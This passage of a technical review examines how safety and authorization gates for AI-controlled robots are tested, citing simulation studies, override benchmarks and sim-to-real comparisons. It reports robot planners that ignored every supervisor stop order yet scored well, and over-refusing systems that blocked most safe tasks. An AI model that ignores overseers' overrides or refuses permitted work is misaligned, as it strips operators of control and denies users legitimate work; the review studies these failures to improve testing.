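| Condition | One look | Up to two looks | Up to two looks, no data older than 100 ms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate scores | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
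| Noisy scores | 5 / 57 | 7 / 18 | 7 / 18 |
| Some touch readings missing | 0 / 42 | 0 / 18 | 0 / 18 |
| Old, reassuring scores | 120 / 0 | 120 / 0 | 0 / 120 |
| Fresh, falsely reassuring scores | 120 / 0 | 120 / 0 | 120 / 0 |

With noisy scores, the second look helped far more often than it hurt, but it did both. If one look passes with probability p, up to two independent looks pass with probability

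1 − (1 − p)²

The study's noise settings imply that a justified action has about a 58% chance of passing one look, and an unjustified action has a 2.7% chance. With two looks, the chances of passing at least once rise to 83% and 5.3%. The risk of passing an unjustified action almost doubles because, when the chance p of passing one look is small, the chance of failing both, (1 − p)², is close to 1 − 2p.

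The formula assumes that the errors are independent. If dirt on the lens causes the wrong reading, the second look will probably repeat it, and the gate will then only add a delay.

The age limit blocked every action based on old data, including the justified ones. Blocking is right when the data contain no current information, but it would stop a robot whose data are always late from ever working. The falsely reassuring scores are a worse problem because they were identical for justified and unjustified actions, so no rule based only on those scores could distinguish the two.

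Li and colleagues do not claim a better decision method, because ordinary yes-or-no logic without their interface reproduced all 1,200 single-look decisions. They also acknowledge that they have no result from a completed physical task.

### Wrong records at a simulated lunar outpost

Gates can treat some actions differently from others. In *Trustworthy agentic lunar robotics*, Huang, Wei and colleagues (2026) simulated a rover that repairs equipment and delivers cargo at a base on the Moon. In one mission, a power unit has failed and the inventory lists a spare module, but the spare doesn't work. Working modules are installed in equipment that is switched on, and pulling one out would permanently damage its connector.

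A foundation model, a large AI model trained for many purposes, plans the repair. It may believe the inventory or skip a check, so a separate program decides which of its proposed steps the rover may take. This program records every relevant fact as true, false or unknown, and it changes an entry only after a measurement. An inventory record can suggest where to look, but it never counts as knowledge. The program then applies two rules:

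- A reversible action may go ahead unless one of its conditions is known to be false.
- An irreversible action may go ahead only if all its conditions are known to be true.

The inventory is good enough for deciding whether to reach for a spare, because the rover loses only a few seconds if the spare isn't there. Handing over cargo, however, is irreversible because the item locks into place. If it is unclear whether the destination is free, the program looks for the quickest measurement that would determine this, which was usually a 5.7-second reading of a serial plate.

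Huang and colleagues ran 21,000 random trials in a simplified simulation with correct observations. In the most extreme settings, every inventory entry was false, or every plan with an irreversible action contained a deliberate mistake. The rover never took an irreversible action whose conditions were false. With a permissive rule that treated unknown conditions as acceptable for all actions, it took such an action in about 7% of trials.

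The zero follows from a mathematical proof. If the program starts from true facts, updates them only from correct measurements and requires every condition for an irreversible action to be known true, those conditions must actually be true. The trials therefore mainly check whether the code follows the proof. They cannot show that a real rover's measurements would be correct.

Huang and colleagues also replayed all 2,033 trials in which the permissive rule had led to a hazardous action, to find out why. In 1,405 of them, nobody had checked the condition that turned out to be false. In another 616, an inconclusive measurement had left the condition undecided. A false inventory entry was responsible in only 12. Most of the hazardous actions therefore resulted from missing information, even though the experiment was designed to include wrong records.

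The rover took no hazardous action in 5,000 trials with observation error rates of up to 2%. It took a hazardous action in two of 1,000 trials at 5% and in four of 1,000 at 10%. These numbers are small because a wrong observation causes harm only if it concerns a condition of an irreversible action.

In a more detailed physics simulation, 0.72% of the rover's observations were wrong, but the rate depended on the measurement. Readings of what the rover was holding were wrong in three of 64 cases (4.7%). These error rates came from a simulated rover, not a physical one. The trials also drew each error independently, whereas glare on a label could make the rover misread it every time.

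A rule that required proof before every action was equally safe in the trials with correct observations, but its overblocking sometimes left the rover stuck. The rover had to empty its gripper before it could read a serial plate. But it could not put down what it was holding until it knew that a surface was free, and it could not find that out without reading a plate. At the highest rate of planning mistakes, the rover completed 561 of 627 missions under this rule, compared with 626 with no planning mistakes.

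### When the missing fact is the hazard

Sometimes nothing contradicts an instruction because the decisive fact is missing. "Bring the bottle from the fridge to the person in the bedroom" sounds harmless, but the bottle might contain medicine or cleaning fluid. *Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems* (Obi, Venkatesh and colleagues, 2026) presents SafeGate, a gate built for such cases.

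A language model examines the command, the scene and what is known about the person, then lists possible hazards and important missing facts. Fixed rules turn this list into a decision. The gate rejects a command if a severe hazard is unavoidable. It defers to a person if a critical fact is missing or if its library has no safeguard for a hazard. Otherwise, it authorises the task with a safety contract.

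A contract contains conditions that must always hold, conditions for particular actions, and conditions for aborting the task. A contract for delivering a cup of hot coffee might require the robot to keep the cup upright, hand it over only if the recipient is awake, and stop if a child runs into its path.

Obi and colleagues compared SafeGate with two general language models and two existing robot safety systems, SELP and RoboGuard, on 230 written tasks.

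| System | Unsafe tasks authorised | Safe tasks blocked or deferred | Ambiguous tasks deferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeGate | 0% | 7.2% | 28.3% |
| GPT-4o | 0% | 48.2% | 91.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0% | 88.0% | 71.7% |
| SELP | 26.0% | 14.5% | Cannot defer |
| RoboGuard | 39.0% | 25.3% | Cannot defer |

Three systems authorised no unsafe tasks, but Gemini 2.5 Flash achieved this by holding up nearly nine in ten safe ones. Judged on unsafe tasks alone, it would have looked as good as SafeGate.

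SafeGate was weak on ambiguous tasks, shown in the last column. The right response to these tasks was to ask, but SafeGate did so in only 28.3% of cases. Its 0% rate of unsafe authorisations does not include them. Obi and colleagues suggest that SafeGate could resolve some of these tasks by reasoning, but accept that its deferrals need further work.

The language model may contribute to the problem because it identifies which missing facts are critical. If it omits the contents of the bottle, the fixed rules will not trigger a question about them. A mocked replay with a stored list of hazards would reproduce the gate's decision exactly without revealing the omission.

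Obi and colleagues also tested 30 scenarios in a household simulator. SafeGate stopped all 30, including ten in which important information was missing. SELP authorised all ten of those, because it derives its restrictions from the wording of the command. But all 30 scenarios were hazardous, so a gate that refused everything would have matched SafeGate. The safe tasks in the written test are therefore better evidence of whether SafeGate can distinguish safe tasks from hazardous ones.

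### Failing a task is not refusing it

Learned robot policies often have no way to refuse an instruction. *ConflictVLA-Bench* (Hou, Wu and Chang, 2026) shows why it can be wrong to count an undone task as a refusal when the instruction conflicts with the scene.

The experiments covered eight policies on simulated tasks from LIBERO. The altered instructions contradicted themselves, named objects that were not there, described positions wrongly or asked for something physically impossible. Each run with an altered instruction had a matching run with a valid instruction and the same starting state, to check that the policy could do the original task.

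The policies completed the original task less often when given conflicting instructions. The drop ranged from 17.3 percentage points for the policy π₀.₅ to 56.2 points for OpenVLA. π₀.₅ still completed the original task in 77.2% of these runs. When an instruction contradicted itself, its success rate fell only from 95.0% to 93.8%.

To find out whether the other runs were refusals, Hou and colleagues measured how far the gripper moved towards the original object:

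approach ratio = min(1, approach in conflicting run / approach in valid run)

If the gripper moves 40 centimetres closer to the object in the valid run and 28 in the conflicting run, the ratio is 0.7. Among failures where the matching valid run had succeeded, the average ratios for the eight policies were between 0.59 and 0.74. Many robots had reached for the object and then missed or dropped it, which Hou and colleagues call "Failed Persistence". Ratios for individual failures varied widely, so not every failure fits this description, but an oracle that checks only the final scene would classify all of them as safe.

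Telling the policies to check the instruction first did not reliably help. OpenVLA's task completion rate fell by 5.4 percentage points with conflicting instructions, but also by 20.2 points with valid ones. For another policy, π₀-FAST, the drops were 20.8 and 38.8 points. The added text seems to have disrupted the policies more than it made them check the instruction.

*The Yes-Man Syndrome* (Yeke, Temirel and colleagues, 2026) tested vision-language models on still images paired with instructions that a robot should not carry out as given, such as a request for a rubber duck that isn't there. The best model abstained in only 39.0% of 6,069 cases. In a smaller test, instructions and examples about when to abstain raised a robot planning model's abstention rate from 18.2% to 93.6%. This improvement is encouraging, but every case called for abstention, so a planner that refused everything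 would have scored 100%. Yeke and colleagues did not measure how many valid instructions the more cautious planner would have refused.

An immediate refusal is not always right, even if the object is missing. In the navigation tasks of *VLN-NF* (2026), the target does not exist, and the robot should gather evidence before reporting that it found nothing. For the request to fetch a cup from a drawer, the oracle should therefore check that the robot opened the drawer before reporting the cup missing. A matching run with the cup inside would identify a robot that always reports it missing.

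## Replay tests of authorization limits

An action can be physically safe and still be forbidden. Suppose a delivery robot may take parcels into a storeroom between 14:00 and 14:30, at the storekeeper's request. At 14:45 the same drive is just as safe, but the approval has expired. The approval also doesn't cover a visitor's request, the records room next door, photographing the shelves, or a different robot, and it ends if the storekeeper withdraws it.

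When a robot's sensors work, their readings agree and the path is clear, a physical safety check has no reason to refuse an unauthorized action. In *AuthGuard-R*, Chepuri and Srivastava (2026) put an authorization check next to a robot's safety check. The authorization check refused all eleven unauthorized cases in a small suite they had built by hand.

### Scripting a permission

The script for such a test needs the corridor and the door, but also the identity of the robot and of the person asking, the task, the place, the time window and the current state of the approval. If someone withdraws the approval, the script has to fix when this happens and how long the message takes to reach the gate. For the storeroom, each test could change one item:

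| Change to the script | Expected behaviour |
|---|---|
| None | Enter and deliver the parcel |
| A visitor makes the request | Refuse |
| The destination is the records room | Refuse |
| The task is to photograph the shelves | Refuse |
| Another robot receives the job | Refuse |
| The robot reaches the door at 14:31 | Wait outside and ask for a new approval |
| The approval record is missing | Wait outside and ask |
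| The storekeeper withdraws approval when the robot is 3 metres from the door | Stop before the door |

The first row tests for overblocking. Only one item changes between that run and any other, so any difference between their results must come from that item.

If an authorization gate finds no record of approval, it should not treat the absence of a refusal as approval. *RegenHarness* (Wang, Jie and colleagues, 2026) describes software that runs long robot missions and decides after each step whether the robot has completed it. The verdict can be satisfied, violated, ambiguous, stale or unsafe, and the step counts as done only if the verdict is "satisfied". Wang, Jie and colleagues insist that missing or stale evidence "must not be coerced into success". Their rule is about progress, but it makes equal sense for permission.

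Wang and colleagues also require a result to match the task, step, attempt and version of the robot's records for which the software requested it. A gate could treat approvals the same way, so that yesterday's approval for a delivery would not open the door today. Testers should script absent, unreadable and outdated records separately, because a program may handle one correctly but ignore the error caused by another.

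The first rule for the oracle is short:

G( entering ⇒ valid )

The robot must have a valid approval whenever it enters the storeroom. The oracle has to use the script to determine whether an approval is valid. If it used the gate's own log, a gate with a slow clock could record an expired approval as valid and still pass the test.

The trace should also contain the reason for each decision, since a gate might refuse the visitor only because it could not read the door number. *Silent Failures in Physical AI* (Or, 2026), a review of ways to authorize robot actions, proposes a standard record for this. It contains the observations, the proposed action, the robot's estimate of its surroundings, the limits in force, the evidence, the decision and any fallback action.

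### When permission ends during a movement

A gate that checks permission only before an action starts cannot respond if someone withdraws permission later. If the storekeeper does so just after the robot has set off on a 12-metre drive at 1.2 metres per second, the robot will keep driving for ten seconds and finish the job.

The gate therefore has to keep checking. If a withdrawal takes m seconds to arrive and the gate checks every c seconds, the robot travels at most

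d = v (m + c) + v²/2a

before it stops, where v is its speed and a is the rate at which it brakes. With a message delay of 0.1 seconds, a check every 0.5 seconds and the brakes from the earlier stopping test, d is 1.2 × 0.6 + 0.48 = 1.20 metres. A robot 3 metres from the door stops well short of it, but a robot 1 metre away may end up 20 centimetres inside the storeroom.

When a robot checks its authorization every half second, a deterministic script tests withdrawal at only one moment in that cycle. If the withdrawal comes just before a check, every replay will show a quick stop. The tester has to shift the withdrawal in small steps across the cycle to find the slowest response.

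The robot needs up to 0.6 seconds to start braking and another 0.8 seconds to stop, so the second rule for the oracle is:

G( moving ⇒ valid ∨ endedAgo ≤ 1.4 s )

Here "endedAgo" is the time since the approval ended. The oracle has to take the robot's movement from the simulated wheels, because a log entry such as "task cancelled" doesn't prove that the robot has stopped. For example, the basic version of RegenHarness treats a task as cancelled as soon as the cancel command returns, and then frees the robot's base for other tasks. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that this works only if the robot stops before the command returns. Other robots must confirm that they have stopped before their bases are freed, or a second task could take control of a base that is still rolling.

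A withdrawal message can also get lost. One remedy is a lease, a permission that expires unless someone renews it. RegenHarness uses leases to keep two programs from driving the same base at once, and Wang and colleagues warn that leases are no substitute for an emergency stop. If the storeroom approval were a two-second lease, the robot would travel at most 1.2 × 2 + 0.48 = 2.88 metres after the last renewal. The drawback is overblocking, since the robot would also stop whenever the network failed for more than two seconds. A test could interrupt the network for 1.9 and then for 2.1 seconds to check both effects.

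A robot that is inside the storeroom when its approval ends still needs permission to leave. The script must therefore specify what the robot may still do, such as driving out by the shortest route, and the second rule needs an exception for only that movement.

### Harnessing Embodied Agents

Published experiments test the decision before an action far more thoroughly than the withdrawal of permission during one. *Harnessing Embodied Agents* (Qin and colleagues, April 2026) tests a design in which an agent proposes actions and a separate layer rules on them. Each of the robot's six skills has a data sheet listing the permissions it needs, its risk and the environments where the robot may use it. A first check decides whether the skill is available. A second can allow the specific request, change it (for example by lowering the speed), deny it or refer it to a person. A program called the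 watcher then monitors the action.

Each combination of method and task went through 1,000 random trials, using five seeds. In half of the trials, the agent attempted something unauthorized, such as entering a forbidden zone or handling a restricted object. In the other half, the agent began a legitimate action but something went wrong during it, such as the robot using too much force or a person coming too close. Withdrawal of permission during an action was not among these problems.

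The comparison included imitations of two published systems, AutoRT and RoboGuard, which check a robot's plans before it acts.

| Method | Unauthorized actions blocked | Violations detected during an action |
|---|---|---|
| No checks | 0% | 0% |
| Fixed rules before the action | 59.5% | 0% |
| Checks inside each skill | 59.5% | 35.1% |
| AutoRT-style filter | 96.2% | 0% |
| RoboGuard-style filter | 96.2% | 0% |
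| Full system | 96.2% | 61.3% |

Three methods have the same result, 96.2%, because they use the same checks before an action. In one set of 1,000 trials, these checks blocked 490 of 507 unauthorized actions and none of the 493 permitted ones. Qin and colleagues attribute this to the simulation's clear-cut rules and expect some overblocking of permitted actions in practice.

Qin and colleagues prove that no request can reach the robot without passing both checks, but they do not prove that the checks give the right answer. The 17 unauthorized actions that got through had passed both. Qin and colleagues explain that such cases depend on context, as when the agent uses a skill outside its permitted environment. Replaying them one at a time would show whether a rule was missing or the code applied it wrongly.

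The 61.3% is much weaker evidence. The program used a random draw to decide whether the watcher detected each violation, without analysing forces or camera images. The chance of detection was set at 30%, 50%, 70% or 90%, depending on the environment. These settings average 60%, so the experiment returned roughly the number that the researchers had put in. To answer this objection, they varied the setting from 0 to 100%, which shows how the results depend on the setting but not how many violations a real watcher would detect.

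The paper also has a problem with how it counts unsafe behaviour. The watcher missed 38.7% of violations, yet the paper reports that the robot continued unsafely in only 22.2%. Most of the gap seems to come from violations in which a person got too close. The watcher ignores people in three of the four environments, and the published figures fit a count in which these cases are neither detected nor unsafe. When the researchers varied this setting, the rates of detection and unsafe continuation added up to 79.6% when the watcher ignored people and 96.4% when it didn't. The difference of 16.8 points is almost exactly the one in six violations that involved people. An oracle for a safety test should count a robot that continues towards a person as unsafe, whether or not its software was set to detect people.

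A separate test covered human approval. The system blocked every unapproved risky request with the approval check in place, and none without the check. The approvals came from a random number generator, so the test shows that the check reads the approval entry, but not what happens when an approval expires or comes from the wrong person.

It is unclear how much the robot moved in the trials. The paper names Gazebo as the simulator, with a robot arm on a mobile base. But all the experiments together took about 4.5 hours, and 1,000 trials for each combination of six methods and eight tasks would leave only about a third of a second per trial, which is very little time to simulate a drive or a grasp. Qin and colleagues left tests with live supervisors, rule changes between environments and a physical robot to future work.

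### EmbodiedGovBench

Later that April, the same group published *EmbodiedGovBench*, a benchmark for such limits (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026). The paper illustrates the benchmark's purpose with an invented kitchen robot that must put a mug on the dining table. The mug is out of sight, and the robot may open the cabinet only with a supervisor's approval. One version of the robot opens the cabinet without asking, while another asks, receives approval after 1.2 seconds and opens it. The mug ends up on the table in both cases, so only the trace shows which version broke the rule.

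The experiment used 125 scenarios in AI2-THOR, a simulator of household rooms, with 25 each for restricted actions, changing conditions, recovery from faults, software upgrades and human override. Two other parts of the benchmark exist only as specifications. One would check whether rules still work when a robot moves to a different setting, and the other would test groups of robots.

The correct answers came from a permissions table that listed every skill as allowed, forbidden or subject to review in each type of room. Qin and colleagues made about one scenario in five impossible to solve perfectly, for example by giving the robot contradictory policies or a supervisor who does not answer in time. When the supervisor does not answer in time, the system has to deny the action, in line with the rule about missing evidence.

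The study compared four planners. The first imitates SayCan, which scores actions by how likely the robot is to manage them. The second pursues only the task. The third imitates Code as Policies, in which a language model writes small programs for the robot. The fourth adds authorization checks and other safeguards to the task-only planner.

| Planner | Share of actions that were unauthorized | Overrides obeyed | Tasks completed in the override test |
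|---|---|---|---|
| SayCan-style | 4.7% | 0% | 100% |
| Task only | 34.1% | 0% | 100% |
| Code-as-Policies-style | 34.1% | 40% | 92% |
| With authorization checks | 0% | 100% | 52% |

The SayCan-style planner had no built-in authorization rules, but it committed few violations because it gave low scores to unfamiliar skills, and the restricted skills were often unfamiliar. Training the robot on more skills could remove this accidental protection.

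The override scenarios come closest to testing a withdrawal of permission. During a task, a simulated supervisor orders the robot to stop, changes what it may do or ends a series of actions. Two planners ignored every order and completed every task, so in this test a high completion rate can be a sign of disobedience. They also received a response time of zero, the best possible value, because they never responded. The planner with authorization checks obeyed every time and scored 0.5. An oracle should report a response time only for runs in which the robot responded.

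None of the override measures records how far the robot moved after the order, so the results show that the planner accepted the order, but not that an arm or a wheel stopped in time.

In the test of restricted actions, the planner with authorization checks completed 84% of the tasks, while the other planners completed all of them. The remaining 16% may be correct refusals, incorrect refusals or both. Qin and colleagues state that a system should not score well by refusing everything, but their results do not include the share of permitted actions that the planner refused.

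### Where the expected answers come from

Authorization suits deterministic replay better than grasping or braking does. The gate reads discrete data, such as a name, a room and a time, and the right answer is known before the run starts. Friction rarely affects the decision, which is why the study with the cup attached to the gripper could produce a thousand identical logs and still exercise its gates. It is also possible to test every combination. Three people, three rooms, two robots, three times of day and four approval states make 216 cases, and one run of each is enough if the replay is truly deterministic. (If a remote language model plans the actions, as GPT-4o did in EmbodiedGovBench, this requires stored answers.)

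Or compares what different methods can contribute to authorization. Simulators can test long sequences of actions and work with any robot policy, including one whose inner workings nobody can inspect. However, they offer no formal guarantees, and the information they give the robot about its surroundings is simulated too. In Or's example, a warehouse robot needs 0.95 metres to stop, including a safety margin, but because of an obstruction its sensors can confirm only 0.8 metres of clear floor. Its outdated map shows a clear aisle. A replay can check that the gate stops the robot from driving on, but it can't measure how often the maps in a real warehouse are out of date.

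Identity data have the same weakness. In a replay, the script specifies who made the request, much as the labelled cases gave CoreSense's gate correct information. In a real building, a visitor might pick up the storekeeper's tablet, or a robot whose position estimate is a metre off might enter the records room while its log shows the storeroom. Testers can script both errors, but a gate that has only the false data will let the robot in even if its rules work well.

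A missing rule is harder to find. If the same permission table supplies both the gate's rules and the oracle's answers, a test can show only that the code follows the table. Suppose nobody has recorded that the storeroom is closed during fumigation. The gate lets the robot in, the oracle's answer is also that it may enter, and all 216 cases pass. The EmbodiedGovBench researchers wrote their own permission tables and want independent experts to check them. Missing rules would be easier to find if someone who knows the site wrote the expected answers without seeing the gate's rules.

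Replays can also make enforcement look faster than it is. In *Harnessing Embodied Agents*, the two checks before an action took less than a millionth of a second on average. Qin and colleagues expect messages between programs on a real robot to add 100 to 500 microseconds per call. Even with that delay, a robot driving at 1.2 metres per second would move less than a millimetre. Most of the 1.2 metres in the storeroom example comes from the interval between checks and from braking, so a replay that leaves out either is weak evidence of where the robot will stop.

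Finally, the software under test may lack functions that its design describes. Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026) report this about their own system in *Evolving Skill Modules under a Fixed Planner*. The system's documentation described four modules for different phases of a task, but each module was a policy for the whole task, and the system switched between them on a timer. Two of the three planned learning methods never ran.

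The safety layer in that system reduced violations by 98 to 100% on five of six simulated tasks, but the robot completed none of the six. A forbidden zone lay across the middle of its workspace, and the layer discarded the robot's entire action on 75 to 100% of the steps. Qin and colleagues did not include task completion in their criteria, so the layer scored almost perfectly despite stopping the robot.

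A tester can check whether the tests detect a missing function by switching functions off one at a time. With the watcher disabled, the robot in the storeroom example should keep driving after the storekeeper withdraws her approval, and the oracle should fail the run. If the run still passes, either something else stopped the robot or the test never depended on the watcher.

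## Checks against physical robots and recorded incidents

In the stopping test, the robot with the 0.3-second watchdog stops 0.66 metres short of the person in every replay. The simulated brakes slow the robot by 1.5 metres per second every second. If the real floor were slippery and allowed only 0.6, the robot would still roll 0.36 metres before braking, but it would then need 1.2²/(2 × 0.6) = 1.20 metres to stop. The total is 1.56 metres and the person is only 1.5 metres away, so the robot would hit them at about 0.27 metres per second.

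Finding this problem requires braking trials on the real floor, as in the earlier polished-floor example. The robot passes only on floors where it can decelerate at more than about 0.63 m/s².

Friction is one of several things a simulator can get wrong. Each example in the table changes one thing in the stopping test and keeps the good brakes unless stated otherwise.

| Source of error | What happens in the real corridor | Result |
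|---|---|---|
| Friction | The floor allows braking at only 0.6 m/s² | Hits the person at 0.27 m/s |
| Contact | The wheels bounce over a cable and lose their grip for 0.2 s | Stops at least 0.42 m short |
| Sensing | The failing scanner sends empty scans for 0.6 s, and each one restarts the watchdog | Hits the person at 0.42 m/s |
| Delay | A busy computer passes on the brake command 0.3 s late | Stops 0.30 m short |
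| Human behaviour | The person walks towards the robot at 1 m/s | Collides while the robot is still moving at 0.5 m/s |

Two errors that are harmless separately can cause a collision together. The robot stops after 1.26 metres when its brakes decelerate it at 0.8 m/s², after 1.20 metres with the late brake command, and after 1.62 metres with both.

Tian and colleagues ran their EAST experiments entirely in simulation. They note that contact forces, sensing and controller timing, among other things, can differ on hardware, and they treat transfer to a physical robot as a separate question that needs its own tests.

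### Early comparisons with hardware

Many software faults show up even in low-fidelity simulations. *Can Robot Navigation Bugs Be Found in Simulation?* (Sotiropoulos et al., 2017) examined 33 bugs from the development history of Mana, an experimental robot for rough terrain. Only one bug needed a high-fidelity simulation to reproduce it. That bug involved mechanical vibration, which the simulator left out. *Software testing of stand-alone systems*, a summary by LAAS-CNRS, the French laboratory behind the study, concludes that low-fidelity tests can find most of these faults.

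The same laboratory then compared simulation with field tests of Oz, an agricultural robot. Waeselynck, Robert and colleagues report that the virtual tests revealed most of the software issues seen in the field, including the one behind the majority of failures. The virtual tests also revealed an issue that the field tests had missed, which the manufacturer confirmed. However, the simulation could produce failures that would not occur in reality.

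These results are encouraging for the use of replays to test the watchdog's code. If a programmer has typed 3.0 seconds instead of 0.3, the replay will fail on any simulated floor. But Mana's developers already knew about the 33 bugs, so the study shows that simulation could reproduce them but doesn't show that a tester would have found them. The study also has little bearing on the slippery floor, because the software has no bug in that case.

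*Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (Fremont, Kim and colleagues, 2020) compared simulated results with those from a real car on a test track in California. The car, driven by the Apollo software, turned right at a junction while a pedestrian dummy crossed the road, hesitated and walked on. A run counted as unsafe if the centres of the car and the dummy came within 2.5 metres of each other.

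The researchers simulated 1,294 versions of this scenario with different timings, and 2% were unsafe. They chose seven versions for the track: two that were unsafe in simulation, three with timings close to unsafe ones, and two well away from them. They then made 23 runs with the real car.

Of the eight runs predicted to be unsafe in simulation, five were unsafe, and in one of those five the car hit the dummy. Of the 15 runs predicted to be safe, 14 were safe. In the remaining run the car came within 1.94 metres of the dummy, although the simulated car had stayed 5.85 metres away. The simulated distance was larger than in one of the two versions chosen as clearly safe, so a wide margin in simulation did not guarantee a safe run.

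Some of the disagreement came from variation between runs on the track. The researchers had to start the dummy by hand when a countdown ended, and in five runs of the same version, the closest distance ranged from 3.4 to 14.4 metres. A single physical run therefore cannot show whether the simulator was right.

### Matched tests in 2025 and 2026

According to *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026), a survey of AI agents that act in the physical world, developers rarely measure whether software that passes a simulated test also passes on the physical robot. Even a large industrial study may lack this comparison. In *Bridging Research and Practice in Simulation-based Testing of Industrial Robot Navigation Systems*, Khatiri, Viña Barrientos and colleagues (2025) tested navigation software for ANYmal, ANYbotics' four-legged inspection robot. A search program moved and resized obstacles to create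 429 difficult simulated tests. One experimental version of the software reached its goal in 40.3% of the tests, and another in 71.2%.

Those figures help engineers choose between versions, but the study has no matched runs on hardware. Its evidence on whether simulation results transfer to real robots is a survey of eight ANYbotics engineers. Half were unconcerned about the gap between simulation and reality, and the rest were only marginally concerned. One had never seen a failure that the tool hadn't already produced. Yet field tests of the company's released software revealed two new types of failure, and another engineer would still retest new software on a real robot.

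Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025), in *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, drove a small model car around indoor courses with obstacles and repeated the tests in simulation with a digital twin, a copy of the car and its surroundings. One driving program was a neural network that steered directly from camera images. The other used a depth sensor to locate obstacles and planned a path around them. A run failed if the car hit an obstacle or left the road.

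| Course | Driving program | Real car failed | Simulated car failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | Camera | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Easy | Depth sensor | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Hard | Camera | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Hard | Depth sensor | 4 of 8 | 0 of 8 |
| Unfamiliar room | Camera | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Unfamiliar room | Depth sensor | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |

The real car failed in seven of 29 runs and the simulated car in five. The simulation reproduced none of the real failures, and all five of its own were false alarms.

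Lambertenghi and colleagues traced the four failures with the depth sensor to perception. When they gave the planner the true positions of the obstacles, neither the real nor the simulated car failed in eight runs. The simulated sensor's readings had been too clean to cause the mistakes that the real sensor caused.

They also tried a mixed-reality test, in which the real car drives with its own sensors and a program inserts simulated obstacles into the sensor data. This produced the same number of failures as the real test in all six rows of the table. However, the mixed-reality test can't be repeated exactly, because a physical car never drives two laps the same way.

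The digital twin's braking distance was about 12% too short. With a 0.3-second watchdog, the robot in the stopping test has more than enough room to stop despite this error. With a 0.8-second watchdog, it would need 1.44 metres to stop in simulation but about 1.51 metres in reality, so it would pass the replay even though the physical robot would hit the person.

*Generalizable Robustness Testing of DNN-Based Robotic Navigation Systems via XAI-Guided Search* (Sohail, Illaramendi and Arrieta, 2026) describes tests of a LeoRover, a small wheeled robot that a neural network steers from camera images. The researchers searched for patches of image noise that would make the robot leave its track. They then tried 60 noise patterns on the real robot and compared each result with two simulated runs, for a total of 120 comparisons.

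The next table combines the three studies. A false alarm is a failure that occurs only in simulation, and a missed failure is one that occurs only on hardware.

| Study | Failed in both | Safe in both | False alarms | Missed failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fremont and colleagues | 5 | 14 | 3 | 1 |
| Lambertenghi and colleagues | 0 | 17 | 5 | 7 |
| Sohail and colleagues | 58 | 31 | 3 | 28 |

The real LeoRover failed in 58 of the 61 cases where the simulated one failed, so a simulated failure was a reliable warning. A simulated pass was much less reliable, because the real robot left its track in 28 of the 59 comparisons where the simulated one stayed on it.

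That is not a general rate of missed failures, because Sohail and colleagues designed the noise to cause trouble and each physical result counts twice. The real track also had tighter turns than the simulated one, which probably explains some of the missed failures. The direction of the errors still matters, because a developer who uses replays in a safety case will mostly present passes.

Other studies compare average success rates in simulation and reality. This can show which of two robot policies is better, but the model car example shows that the rates can be similar even when none of the individual failures match.

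Developers can also combine simulated and real trials statistically. According to *Physical AI*, this gives a valid confidence interval for the real success rate with 20 to 25% fewer hardware trials than hardware testing alone.

### Failures caused by the simulator

Simulators can also produce failures that no physical robot would have. In one run described in *When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy*, a robot places a can in a basket and lets go. In one 4-millisecond physics step, the can's speed jumps from 0.2 to 22 metres per second, although the robot is not touching it. The can flies out and the benchmark records a failure by the robot.

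The physics engine, PhysX, had wrongly calculated that the can overlapped the thin wall of the basket. PhysX removes an overlap by pushing the objects apart, and here it did so in one 4-millisecond step. The median false overlap on this task was 21.5 millimetres, and removing that in one step requires a speed of 5.4 metres per second.

SimuGuard, the auditing tool discussed earlier, detects such events from sudden movements. It looks for an object that touched something within the last 40 milliseconds, is moving faster than 0.5 metres per second, and has changed velocity by at least 0.35 metres per second in one step. The object must also travel at least 4 centimetres soon afterwards, and either fly free or stay in violent contact with its container.

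SimuGuard then discards movements that have an ordinary explanation. An object that falls from height h reaches a speed of √(2gh), where g is the acceleration due to gravity, so a 20-centimetre drop produces about 2 metres per second. SimuGuard keeps an event only if the object moves at more than 1.5 times the speed a fall would produce. The can would have had to fall about 25 metres to reach 22 metres per second. The tool also discards movements that the robot causes by pushing another object, as when it shoves a basket and moves the bread inside.

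On the RoboTwin benchmark, these events were concentrated in five tasks, all involving thin-walled containers. For one policy, 40 of the 44 failures on these tasks contained such an event, compared with 12 of 146 failures on the other 45 tasks. The six RoboTwin tasks in the EAST experiments are not among the five. Benchmarks that run on MuJoCo, which separates overlapping objects more gradually, had far fewer events. SimuGuard found them in two of 400 LIBERO runs and five of 300 RoboCasa runs.

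An event during a failed run did not always cause the failure. When SimuGuard replayed the 40 failures with a limit on how fast PhysX could push the object out, 21 became successes. The policy had also succeeded in 19 runs with such an event, sometimes because the can landed back in the basket. Ten of those runs became failures when replayed with the limit.

Correcting the faulty threshold in PhysX worked better. The policy then succeeded in 98 of 100 new runs on the five tasks, compared with 89 before. Unlike the original, the corrected simulator also ranked five policies in the same order as tests on a real robot.

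Five robotics engineers checked SimuGuard's verdicts by watching video clips. On the can and basket task, they judged 37 of 40 flagged events physically implausible, and none of 20 difficult comparison clips. On two other benchmarks, RoboLab and RoboDojo, only 26% and 30% of the checked flags were correct, but only one physically implausible event turned up in 200 unflagged runs. SimuGuard is therefore good at selecting runs for a person to inspect, but a developer who deleted every flagged failure would risk deleting genuine ones.

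SimuGuard can detect the flying can because no real can moves that way. It would not flag a robot that brakes at 1.5 m/s² on a floor that allows only 0.6 m/s², because many robots brake that hard on many floors. Finding this error requires measuring the floor's friction.

### Turning a recorded incident into a test

After an accident, developers may rebuild the event in simulation to find its cause and test a repair. Suppose the robot has hit the person on the slippery floor. Its log contains the last scan, the brake command and the wheel speeds, but not the friction of the floor or the person's position after the scanner failed. The developers have to estimate these from braking trials, a security camera or witnesses. The logged wheel speeds can also be misleading, because if the wheels lock, their sensors show a speed of zero while the robot is still sliding.

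Developers can check the reconstruction by applying the recorded commands to the simulated robot and seeing whether it moves as the real one did. *Recova* (2026), a system that helps robot arms recover from failed attempts, automates this step. An AI coding agent builds the scene from camera images and recorded arm movements, then adjusts object positions and contact properties until the replay matches the camera views.

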